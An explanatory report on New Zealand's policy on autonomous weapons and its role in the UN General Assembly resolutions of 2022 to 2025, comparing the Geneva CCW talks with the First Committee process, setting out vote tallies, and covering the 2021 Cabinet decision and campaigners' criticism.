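# New Zealand and the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

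## New Zealand's policy and the two UN forums

Since 2022 New Zealand has backed an Austrian-led effort to bring autonomous weapons before the United Nations General Assembly in New York. It joined a joint statement there in 2022, sponsored the resolutions that followed, sent its views to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 and supported two days of consultations in 2025. Its reasons are not obvious, because states had been discussing the same weapons in Geneva since 2014, New Zealand was already taking part in those talks and meant to continue, and a General Assembly resolution on the subject creates no legal duty. It is also hard to tell how much of the effort was New Zealand's own. In October 2025 its delegation described the country as "a main sponsor" of that year's resolution (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade [MFAT], *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement*, 2025). In the general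 debate that month, it congratulated Austria for convening the cross-regional group of countries working on the issue (MFAT, *United Nations General Assembly*, 2025).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This is a working definition, because states have not agreed on a legal one. In MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), New Zealand argued for a flexible, technology-neutral definition, since a narrow one could leave out weapons that nobody has built yet.

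The working definition of autonomous weapons is broad. New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute recording the decision behind the country's policy, describes a spectrum from existing, acceptable systems to future "fully" autonomous ones intended to operate completely outside human control. The risks generally increase along that spectrum. Not all of these weapons use artificial intelligence, according to *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, but recent advances in AI have made them potentially more mobile and capable.

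The UN usually calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). New Zealand omits "lethal" and explains why in a footnote to the 2024 submission. Lethality is not a formal term of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and New Zealand is concerned with the use of force, whether or not a particular system kills. A machine that selects and destroys a radar station, or wounds people without killing them, raises the same question of who chose the target.

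### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons dates from 2016 and meets twice a year, according to MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. New Zealand counted 126 parties to the treaty in May 2024, most of them in the "Global North". The international lawyer Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the number had reached 128 by November 2026. All 193 UN member states belong to the General Assembly, and each has one vote.

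The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. By 2023 New Zealand was openly impatient with the results. In May of that year, Borrie reminded the GGE on New Zealand's behalf that it had been discussing the issue "in some shape or form for about a decade" (*Meeting of the High Contracting Parties*, 2023). Borrie thought that understanding had advanced since the group agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019, but that an outsider could not tell this from its recent reports. The GGE later worked under a mandate to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", which New Zealand quoted back to it in MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the parties agreed in November 2026 to develop rules by 2028, but opposition from the United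 States, Russia and Israel had weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

In New York, the First Committee handles autonomous weapons. It is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and all member states sit on it. It adopts texts by a majority of those voting yes or no, so abstentions do not count. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly on what it calls important questions, but no state has a veto at either stage. For example, the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that on 4 November 2025 the committee adopted a Russian draft on not being the first to place weapons in outer space by 121 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions. New Zealand, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 52 states that voted against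 it, any one of which could have stopped it under the Geneva rule.

The CCW also has a narrower mandate than the General Assembly. It deals with weapons in armed conflict, and its discussions stay close to IHL. The General Assembly can discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, so its resolutions can also cover human rights, policing or the spread of weapons to armed groups, all of which New Zealand raised with the Secretary-General in 2024.

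In principle, the CCW in Geneva has the advantage in legal effect. Its parties can negotiate a new protocol, which would bind the states that join it. If the large military powers accepted such a protocol, it would cover many of the weapons that most need regulating. The General Assembly can only recommend. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, call meetings and put the subject on the next year's agenda. It can also convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but the resulting treaty would also bind only the states that join it.

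Two critics of New Zealand's government disagreed about the UN's usefulness in RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025). Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, called the UN ineffective because states could easily veto any move. Phil Twyford, a former disarmament minister, saw it as the place to start a debate that could lead to a separate treaty that no state could veto, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Walsh's complaint applies well to the Geneva forum but poorly to the General Assembly, where the difficulty is that states that lose a vote carry on as before.

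### From draft to resolution

One state, or a few, will draft a First Committee resolution. If the subject came up the year before, they normally mark their changes in the earlier resolution. They then hold informal consultations, where other delegations ask for additions and deletions. Most of the bargaining happens during these consultations, before the UN Secretariat receives the draft. The UN's *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals* describe the procedure for the full Assembly, and the committee's practice is close to it.

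During negotiations, the main sponsors can open the draft on an online portal for other states to add their names. States that sign before the draft is submitted are listed on the printed version, which the Secretariat edits and issues in the UN's six official languages. Others can join until the draft is adopted. In 2023, for instance, New Zealand was among the states that submitted a draft on responsible behaviour in space, and Burkina Faso, Chile and Türkiye joined afterwards, according to UN records. On the day of the vote, the committee's secretary shows the latest names on a screen and invites any remaining delegations to join by pressing a button.

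If nobody asks for a vote, the committee adopts the draft without one, as it did in 2024 with a text on the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty, which appears in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024). Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote on the draft or a separate vote on a single paragraph. The committee votes on the paragraph first. If the paragraph loses, the committee removes it and votes on the rest of the draft.

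Paragraph votes let a state object to part of a resolution without opposing the whole. One paragraph of the 2025 text on disarmament and development passed by 112 votes to 3, with 49 abstentions. The whole text passed by 172 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that tracks the committee. Delegations can also explain their votes before or after the committee acts.

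A draft that the committee adopts is only a recommendation to the plenary, the full General Assembly, which votes again, usually in December. Both have the same members, but the vote totals change a little. For example, the text on disarmament and development went from 172 votes in favour to 178. If the plenary adopts the draft, it becomes a General Assembly resolution and gets a number, such as 78/241 for the first one on autonomous weapons.

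### What a sponsor takes on

A sponsor publicly endorses the whole text of a resolution and cannot withdraw its name once the Assembly has adopted it. Under rule 128 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, sponsors also may not explain their votes, as the chair reminded delegations in the October 2021 record (United Nations, 2021). Mexico could vote for the Russian space draft in 2025 and then tell the committee that its support implied no right to put weapons in orbit, but a sponsor of that draft could not have added such a reservation. A government with serious doubts about one paragraph therefore has a reason to vote yes without sponsoring the resolution.

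A delegation that sponsors a resolution still has to vote on it. Sponsorship does not change the state's domestic law, restrict what its armed forces may buy and use, or commit it to sponsoring next year's text or joining any future treaty.

A place on the list also does not show who wrote what. The UN's guidelines use "main sponsor" for a state that opens a draft to others, and they attach no further duties to the term. New Zealand called itself a main sponsor in 2025 and in an earlier speech, MFAT's *United Nations General Assembly*. The term indicates that New Zealand was more involved with the text than the dozens of states that merely signed, but it is not evidence that New Zealand drafted any particular line.

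### The policy behind the diplomacy

New Zealand's diplomats put the country's name to these texts under a policy that Cabinet settled in 2021, under Jacinda Ardern's Labour government, when Twyford was Minister of Disarmament and Arms Control. Before Cabinet's decision, in August that year, Twyford hosted a dialogue at Parliament on autonomous weapons and human control, where, RNZ reported, he pointed to a survey showing widespread opposition to their use. MFAT had commissioned the survey of 2,000 New Zealanders, 72% of whom opposed the use of AWS in war. One of their main concerns was that it crossed a moral line. Officials also heard ethical objections when they consulted academics, technical experts, businesses and civil society groups.

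Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee made the decision on 16 November 2021, with Ardern in the chair, and Twyford announced it two weeks later. The policy was milder than the survey might suggest. Ministers agreed that new rules and limits on autonomous weapons were urgently needed, "including to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". New Zealand would argue for a legally binding instrument and meanwhile support guidelines, declarations and other non-binding steps, provided they did not hinder a treaty.

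New Zealand's policy centres on what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. The prohibition would cover any system that is not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal and ethical requirements. For other systems, New Zealand wants rules that keep sufficient human control or oversight throughout the weapon's life. A drone that roams a city for days and attacks whatever resembles a military vehicle would plausibly be prohibited. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, and that the crew can switch off, would plausibly need only regulation. In a 2024 statement to the GGE, published by MFAT, New Zealand welcomed other states' growing support for this approach. It does not seek a blanket ban because, according to its 2024 submission, lawful systems may have legitimate military uses and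 a total ban would not win broad support at present.

Campaigners were generally pleased with the policy. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "a good basis to move forward" in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*. Human Rights Watch (2021) also welcomed it, but argued that killing or injuring people based on sensor data processed by machines would violate human dignity. But the Cabinet minute contains no separate prohibition on weapons that target people, and no promise of a New Zealand law.

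The policy takes account of New Zealand's allies. Ministers noted that the country's close military partners were pursuing autonomous weapons, and Twyford's announcement, carried by Inside Government, promised that the Defence Force would stay interoperable with them. That part of the policy was still active in July 2026, when New Zealand joined an American project to speed up the military use of AI, as reported in the Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026).

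Cabinet looked first to Geneva, where it wanted the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021 to give the GGE a "forward-leaning mandate". But it also told officials to stay open to other opportunities, and to seek a leading role in a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups, both within the CCW and in "any other credible fora that emerge". The minute does not mention the General Assembly, but its wording is broad enough to include it. When Austria raised the subject there in 2022, New Zealand's diplomats could support the move without a new decision from ministers.

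A new coalition government led by the National Party took office under Christopher Luxon in November 2023 and reconfirmed the 2021 position in January 2024, after a briefing from officials. The briefing stressed both human oversight and access to technology that New Zealand needed for its own security and for working with its partners.

The new government gave the policy less support at home. It appointed no disarmament minister and left the subject to Todd McClay, an associate foreign minister. In 2022 MFAT had set up a working group of officials and up to eight outside experts to develop the policy in more detail. RNZ reported that the group met only a few times before the ministry stopped it in 2024, though the ministry says it "paused" the group. The coalition has since lost its majority in the 2026 election, and Luxon needs another party's support to stay in office, according to Daily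 Maverick's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

Walsh told RNZ in March 2025 that New Zealand was "less and less engaged with this problem". It had sent one person to each of two international summits on military AI and endorsed neither outcome. McClay answered that "New Zealand's voice is clear". The government said that initiatives on military AI had multiplied and that it had chosen to concentrate on the UN and on a voluntary declaration led by the United States.

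## The 2022 joint statement and the first resolution in 2023

In 2022 the states that wanted the General Assembly to take up autonomous weapons could begin with a draft resolution in the First Committee or with a joint statement, which one state reads out for every state that agrees with it. Austria began with a joint statement and submitted a draft resolution a year later.

### Why a statement came first

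A resolution can do more than a joint statement, which doesn't require anyone to act. But a draft resolution makes every delegation take a position, and a poor result would have helped the states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. A joint statement records only its supporters, and governments that disagree about what to do can still sign it if the wording allows it.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, wrote in its commentary *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that Austria had drafted the statement for broad appeal and avoided contentious issues. The group thought that the politics around the statement mattered more than its wording, because states that usually sat in opposing camps in the CCW had agreed to support it together. The timing was also useful, because the parties to the CCW would meet less than four weeks later to decide whether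 to continue their work on autonomous weapons in 2023.

New Zealand signed the joint statement although its own policy demanded a treaty and the statement did not. It had little reason to hold out for a stronger text, because a delegation that signs a joint statement can still ask for more in its own speech, as New Zealand did on the same day.

### What the 70 states agreed on

Alexander Kmentt, head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, read the statement to the First Committee on 21 October 2022. *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, includes the full text and the signatories, and describes the statement as the largest cross-regional one in UN discussions of the subject up to then. The signatories included New Zealand, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Japan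 and South Korea, as well as small states such as Kiribati, Lesotho and San Marino. China, India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye did not sign.

The 70 states agreed that autonomy in weapons raised serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, which states urgently needed to address, and that people must remain accountable for decisions to use force. They also said that views in Geneva had converged on the two-tier approach. Their version was narrower than New Zealand's because it would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with IHL, while New Zealand's policy also applies an ethical test.

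The signatories to the 2022 joint statement did not agree on whether the rules must be binding. The statement does not contain the terms "treaty" or "legally binding". It called for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", and later for "internationally agreed rules and limits" where these were appropriate and necessary. Either a treaty or a voluntary code would fit that description. The United States could therefore sign, although it told the committee a year later that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

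The wording on human control was similarly loose. People had to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement", and the signatories acknowledged that states understood such terms differently.

Austria also left the choice of forum open. The 70 states asked the Secretary-General to press for an outcome at the GGE, but then urged the parties to the CCW, "together with all UN Member States", to intensify their consideration of the issue. The phrase did not commit anyone to a process in New York, but those who wanted one could build on it.

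### New Zealand's own speech and the UNIDIR work

Nicholas Clutterbuck, a policy adviser, spoke for New Zealand in the same debate. Clutterbuck called for "new, legally binding rules and limits", described them as one of the most pressing items on the disarmament agenda, and blamed "the efforts of a few" for frustrating progress in the CCW. Clutterbuck also cited Austria's statement as evidence that states were nevertheless converging. The text of the speech that MFAT published still has "[x]" in place of the number of signatories, presumably because Austria was collecting names until the last moment.

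Clutterbuck said it was now up to the parties to the CCW to turn their shared understandings into formal, agreed progress, and did not ask for a General Assembly resolution. In October 2022 New Zealand was thus asking for more on substance than the 70 states had agreed, but it still wanted the CCW in Geneva to deliver it.

Clutterbuck told the committee that New Zealand had also sponsored work by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) to identify areas of convergence between states, including a workshop in Geneva earlier that year. Like the joint statement, this work started from what states already agreed on. Clutterbuck presented it as a contribution to progress and did not claim that Austria had used the results in its text.

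### From statement to draft resolution

The supporters then had to decide whether to repeat the statement in 2023 or try for a resolution, and how much to ask for. Article 36, which wanted them to go furthest, argued that in 2023 states should choose whether to negotiate a legal instrument in a free-standing process or in one with a UN mandate.

In July 2023 the Secretary-General's policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* urged states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In September WILPF UK (2023), the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that a General Assembly resolution would support this call and that states from all regions could contribute in the Assembly.

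There was also a case for waiting, because the GGE had adopted a report by consensus earlier in the year and the parties to the CCW would settle its next mandate in November. Brazil, which had chaired the group for two years, warned the First Committee on 10 October against "competing processes" and against using votes as a scorecard, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 8th meeting* (2023). The warning was general, and Brazil later voted for Austria's draft.

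Christine Nam of New Zealand chaired that afternoon's meeting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists her as one of the committee's three vice-chairs for the session. A vice-chair presides on behalf of the whole committee, so the post is not evidence that New Zealand influenced the draft.

Austria submitted the draft, numbered L.56, the next day. A cross-regional group of states had developed it through consultations in Geneva and New York, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United Nations library record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists New Zealand among the draft's 27 original sponsors, 24 of which had also signed the 2022 statement. Austria had 42 co-sponsors by the time of the committee's vote, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Australia and Japan, which had all signed the statement, were not among them.

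The United Nations' *First Committee, 19th meeting* (2023) records New Zealand telling the committee on 23 October that it was "pleased to be a main sponsor". Its delegate, De Schot, said that the risks of autonomous weapons warranted consideration by the full UN membership, and encouraged other delegations to support the draft resolution and consider co-sponsoring it. These remarks were one short paragraph at the end of a speech on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade, and did not repeat the previous year's call for binding rules. Before the vote, the committee's secretary named only Austria as having submitted the draft. The record therefore confirms that New Zealand was an early sponsor, but not that it wrote any of the text.

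### What resolution 78/241 contains

The draft became resolution 78/241. In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It expresses concern about an arms race and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. It also praises the CCW talks, "underlining the significant progress made in these discussions". It notes a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies and acknowledges conferences that the Netherlands, Costa Rica and Luxembourg hosted in 2023.

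The four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done, are short. The committee voted on each of them separately.

| Paragraph | What the Assembly does | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stresses the urgent need to address the concerns about autonomous weapons, in particular through the GGE | 154 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | Asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report to the next session | 150 | 0 | 16 |
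| 3 | Asks the Secretary-General to invite views from international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry | 152 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Puts autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of the next session | 154 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole draft | | 164 | 5 | 8 |

The resolution does not call for negotiations or set a deadline for a treaty. This was a deliberately small step, given that the draft followed an appeal for states to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026 (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The practical gains were the report and the agenda item. The report let every UN member put its position in writing, whether or not it belonged to the CCW. With the agenda item in place, supporters would not have to argue the next year about whether the Assembly should discuss the subject.

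### Russia's objections and the sponsors' answer

Russia spoke against the draft just before the vote on 1 November. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate, Belousov, said the draft was aimed at undermining the GGE, which was "the only and best forum" for the subject. Belousov argued that all the key states working on the technology took part in the GGE, and that the group balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Moving the subject to any other forum, including the UN in New York, would in Belousov's view be counterproductive and divide the discussion.

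Russia also objected to the substance. It considered the draft one-sided, arguing that autonomous weapons could do some tasks better than human operators and reduce the likelihood of error. In its view IHL already applied in full and needed no updating, so it opposed a new binding instrument and a moratorium. It voted against paragraph 3, which invited outside experts, and paragraph 4, on the agenda item, and abstained on paragraphs 1 and 2.

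The sponsors' main answer was that a General Assembly resolution would help the CCW talks in Geneva. Paragraph 1 of the draft gave the GGE a central place. Switzerland, which called itself an early sponsor, told the committee on 23 October that it sought to give the CCW "the necessary impetus to start negotiations". The European Union, to which many of the sponsors belong, called the CCW "the relevant forum" that same day but added "we expect it to deliver results", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th meeting* (2023).

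New Zealand's reason was slightly different. It argued that the weapons warrant consideration by all UN members, which gives the Assembly a reason to discuss them whatever happens in Geneva. If a resolution's purpose were only to push the Geneva talks along, the Assembly could drop the subject once those talks produced rules. New Zealand had not given up on the CCW, however. In May, the New Zealand Delegation (2023) had urged the GGE to move quickly because, it said, the face of conflict was already changing.

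Russia's suspicion had some basis. Article 36 had openly argued for negotiations outside the CCW. Egypt, which voted for the draft, complained that progress in the GGE was "quite minimal" and called the UN the most inclusive and effective platform for developing rules. The United States and Australia also voted for the draft, but told the committee that they opposed a parallel process. They expected the Secretary-General's report to feed into the GGE's work. Both camps could support the draft because it gave no body in New York a mandate to negotiate.

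Some supporters of the draft shared the unease about Geneva. South Africa voted for the draft as a whole but abstained on paragraph 2, arguing that states had already made their views known in the CCW and that the report would cost too much. South Korea also voted for the draft but warned against setting "an arbitrary deadline". Sponsors may not explain their votes, so governments with such reservations had good reason not to sponsor it. New Zealand had no reservations to record, and it voted for the whole draft and for all eleven paragraphs on which the committee voted separately.

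### The committee's vote under both decision rules

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The draft passed in New York by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Abstentions were not counted, so it needed 85 of 169 votes and received 79 more than that. It would also have met a two-thirds requirement of 113 votes. If all eight abstaining states had voted no, the draft would still have passed by 164 votes to 13.

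The CCW in Geneva decides by consensus. Russia and India, two of the five states that voted against the resolution, both belong to it, so either could have blocked the same text there alone, despite the 164 votes in favour. The eight abstentions would not have blocked it, because consensus requires only that no state objects.

The comparison simplifies what happens in Geneva, where fewer states take part and delegations bargain first, rarely putting forward a text they know someone will block. A version of L.56 that Russia could accept would probably have left out the agenda item and the invitation to civil society, so the consensus rule would have changed the text before anyone had to object to it.

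The plenary adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. According to the lists that Human Rights Watch published, Niger abstained after opposing the resolution in the committee, and Madagascar and South Sudan abstained after supporting it there. Fewer states voted in favour than in the committee, mostly because some did not vote. New Zealand's government changed between the two votes, but the country was not among the 15 that opposed the resolution or abstained.

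## The 2024 submission and the 2025 consultations in New York

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office asked every state for its views on autonomous weapons, as the General Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. Some states replied in groups. New Zealand wrote its own reply, dated 21 May, and 41 other UN members also replied individually. The 2022 joint statement and the resolution contained only what dozens of governments could accept, so a national reply gave New Zealand room to argue for its own policy.

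### Why existing law is not enough

New Zealand agreed with Russia that international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. Russia concluded from this that states needed no new treaty. But in its 2024 submission, which MFAT published in full, New Zealand argued that people might be unable to follow the existing rules when they use autonomous weapons, or to enforce those rules afterwards.

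One of those rules is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, so a person's status can change in seconds. New Zealand thought that recognising such a change required detailed judgement of the situation, and that it was not yet clear how an AWS would do this.

Proportionality is even harder to assess, because an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, which means predicting events as well as identifying objects. New Zealand called this "in essence a human decision-making process", one that draws on operational experience, law and ethics and is difficult to turn into code. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a commander who cannot judge whether the harm would be excessive will struggle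 to decide which precautions to take.

New Zealand argued that even if a machine could make such judgements, a person would still have to be accountable for an unlawful attack, and it was not clear how states could ensure this.

States already have a duty to review whether new weapons are lawful. New Zealand wanted stronger reviews but did not think they would be enough. Governments follow no common standard and need not share their results, and reviewers may be unable to tell how an autonomous system would behave on a particular occasion.

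Some governments viewed the technology more favourably. The Secretary-General's summary of the replies includes the argument that AWS could protect civilians by being more precise and avoiding mistakes that operators make because of their mental or physical state. New Zealand accepted that some systems might have legitimate military benefits. But a good average record would not make an unpredictable system lawful to use, or establish who was responsible when it went wrong.

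The submission also covered dangers outside the laws of war. It said that targeting by algorithm could be arbitrary or reflect biased data, and so violate human rights. New Zealand thought it "almost certain" that armed groups would eventually obtain AWS, and feared that authoritarian governments would use them against their own citizens. It also warned that states might resort to force more readily, and that a disaster with these weapons could damage public acceptance of AI in general.

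### What New Zealand proposed

New Zealand's proposals followed the two-tier approach, but the wording of the prohibition was ambiguous. It would cover AWS that cannot comply with IHL "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Read literally, this bans only weapons that fail both tests. New Zealand probably meant that failing either was enough, because it wrote elsewhere in the submission that systems meeting both requirements might have legitimate uses. It did not list the ethical requirements. Later in 2024, in a statement to the GGE published by MFAT, its delegate De Schot gave compliance with IHL as the only test for the proposed prohibition.

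New Zealand wanted the controls on the remaining systems to vary with their degree of autonomy. It rejected a blanket ban "at this time", which left room to reconsider.

New Zealand had recently endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It believes such voluntary texts spread good practice and build norms while states work towards binding rules, and could later help states carry out those rules. The risk is that governments will treat the voluntary texts as sufficient.

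New Zealand called the GGE useful but wanted the General Assembly to discuss AWS as well, because these weapons could affect whole societies and because rules made with every state's participation protect smaller states. It also complained that international organisations and civil society had recently found it harder to access the CCW discussions. It argued that past advances in weapons law had often come only after outsiders supplied new evidence and arguments.

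New Zealand "takes note" of the joint call for negotiations that the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made in October 2023, but it neither asked the Assembly to negotiate a treaty nor adopted the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline.

### Criticism from New Zealand campaigners

Peace Movement Aotearoa, a national network of peace groups, coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign in New Zealand. The two sent a joint submission four days after the government's, and the United Nations published both submissions. The campaigners wanted any treaty to start by prohibiting systems that target people, a ban the government had not proposed. They also wanted it to cover software that selects targets for human operators, and cited Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They wanted the treaty to apply to police, border forces and prisons as well. They argued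 that negotiations should begin without delay in a forum free from "the threat of veto".

A year later, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand criticised the government directly in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025). They argued that states developing AI targeting systems promoted "responsible" military AI to weaken the push for a treaty. They said New Zealand had endorsed the American declaration "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine", and warned that closer integration with the American and Australian armed forces would spread the technology to countries that could not develop it themselves.

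The government explained its reasoning in the January 2024 briefing, which emphasised human oversight and access to technology. RNZ reported that officials also expected AI to improve speed, accuracy and understanding of events. The Defence Force was already using AI to launch decoys automatically against incoming torpedoes and missiles.

The briefing partly supports the critics because it names interoperability as a national interest. But it does not show that New Zealand endorsed the declaration specifically to comply with American doctrine, and the campaigners cited no document for that claim. New Zealand still called for a treaty and sponsored the next resolution after endorsing the declaration.

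### The Secretary-General's report

The Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, is dated 1 July 2024 and runs to 179 pages. It includes a shortened version of New Zealand's submission and a link to the full one. The shortened version leaves out the passages on the American declaration and on civil society's access to the CCW.

The United Nations summarised the replies without naming the states behind each view, so New Zealand's influence on the summary is hard to trace. New Zealand wrote that autonomy exists along a spectrum and that a range of controls "may have to be articulated". The summary makes the same point in almost the same words, with "measures" in place of "controls". The drafters may have taken the sentence from New Zealand, but other governments could have written something similar.

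Many states supported the two-tier approach, and many considered the GGE the right forum. Several wanted to negotiate a treaty, while several others thought one unnecessary. In his conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the replies as a whole, calling machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and again asking for a treaty by 2026. He also encouraged the Assembly to continue its work and suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations".

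### Consultations or negotiations

In the autumn of 2024 Austria and its partners could take up this suggestion or ask the Assembly to start negotiating a treaty. The 2026 deadline was an argument for negotiations. PAX, a peace organisation, had told the Secretary-General that the Assembly seemed the best forum and that talks should start that year. But the GGE was already working on elements of an instrument, and several states had warned that a parallel process could be counterproductive. The sponsors would probably have lost many of their 2023 votes if they had proposed negotiations.

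The main sponsors of draft resolution L.77 proposed consultations. Stop Killer Robots called the draft "a modest approach" and thought the sponsors had taken care to make it support the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

The draft became resolution 79/62, published by the United Nations. In it the Assembly decided to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025, "in full complementarity with" the GGE. Complementarity means that work in New York should support the GGE and not replace it. The sponsors wrote several safeguards into the text to ensure this:

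- The meeting would consider the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the GGE had not discussed in detail.
- The GGE's chair could come and brief the participants.
- The meeting would follow a session of the GGE, if possible.
- The Assembly urged the GGE to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025, and encouraged more states to join the CCW.

All states could take part fully, as could the ICRC, international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly gave the meeting no mandate to negotiate and did not ask anyone to report on it afterwards. It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty without endorsing them.

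### New Zealand's sponsorship and the votes

In the First Committee that October, New Zealand's delegate Kate de Boer said the country was "pleased to be a main sponsor" of the resolution. In the speech, published by MFAT, she repeated New Zealand's 2023 argument for involving all UN members and described the previous year's text as "led by Austria".

The United Nations record of the draft lists New Zealand among its 16 original sponsors, together with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico and others. Another 12 countries joined later. The record does not identify the main sponsors. Austria introduced the draft on behalf of a group of countries, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

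The draft had 28 sponsors, well below the 43 of 2023, but support in the vote did not drop similarly. The committee approved the draft on 5 November and the plenary adopted it on 2 December. Russia and Israel asked for separate votes, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

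| Part of the draft | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135–2–19 | 138–1–20 |
| Paragraph 7: convenes the consultations | 133–3–19 | 136–2–20 |
| Paragraph 9: two days in New York, open to all | 131–4–20 | 134–3–21 |
| Paragraph 12: puts the subject on the next agenda | 144–2–9 | 150–2–8 |
| Whole draft | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |

The New York meeting had less support than the resolution as a whole. Some governments accepted another resolution but abstained on the part that set up the meeting.

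Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the draft both times. Russia said the draft had the same unacceptable aim as resolution 78/241, and also opposed ten of the draft's paragraphs individually, according to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). India, which had voted against the 2023 draft in committee, abstained in the plenary. So did China, Israel, Fiji, Ukraine and five eastern European NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). Many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

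Between the two votes, on 13 November, New Zealand's ambassador in Geneva, Lucy Duncan, told the parties to the CCW there that the consultations were "complementary to the work of the GGE, and will add momentum and inclusivity". She also said that the CCW had "continued value" in setting rules on specific weapons, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention* (2024). She told the parties that New Zealand had again supported "Austria's resolution", but did not call New Zealand a main sponsor.

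### The meeting of 12 and 13 May 2025

The New York consultations followed the GGE's March 2025 session, as the Assembly had wanted. Ninety-six states took part. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* describes the consultations as the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York.

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, briefed the participants, and UN officials introduced the Secretary-General's report. Separate sessions then covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, as well as regional conferences on autonomous weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs posted the programme and many of the statements.

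Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, wrote that one of the meeting's successes was giving delegations without representation at the GGE a chance to learn and contribute, but did not name those delegations. States outside the CCW can attend the GGE as observers but have no part in its decisions. In New York they took part on the same terms as everyone else, although the meeting had no decisions to make.

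The discussion was also broader than in Geneva. Participants spoke at length about human rights, including the use of autonomous weapons by police and at borders. Malawi warned that algorithms could lead to killing based on skin colour, gender or race. Privacy International, a campaign group, questioned how armed forces and police obtained the data used in such systems. Some participants suggested that a treaty should also provide for helping victims and repairing environmental damage.

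Acheson reported that most of the states and civil society groups strongly supported a treaty. This does not show how a vote on negotiations would have gone, because Acheson also wants a treaty and states that favour one had more reason to attend and speak.

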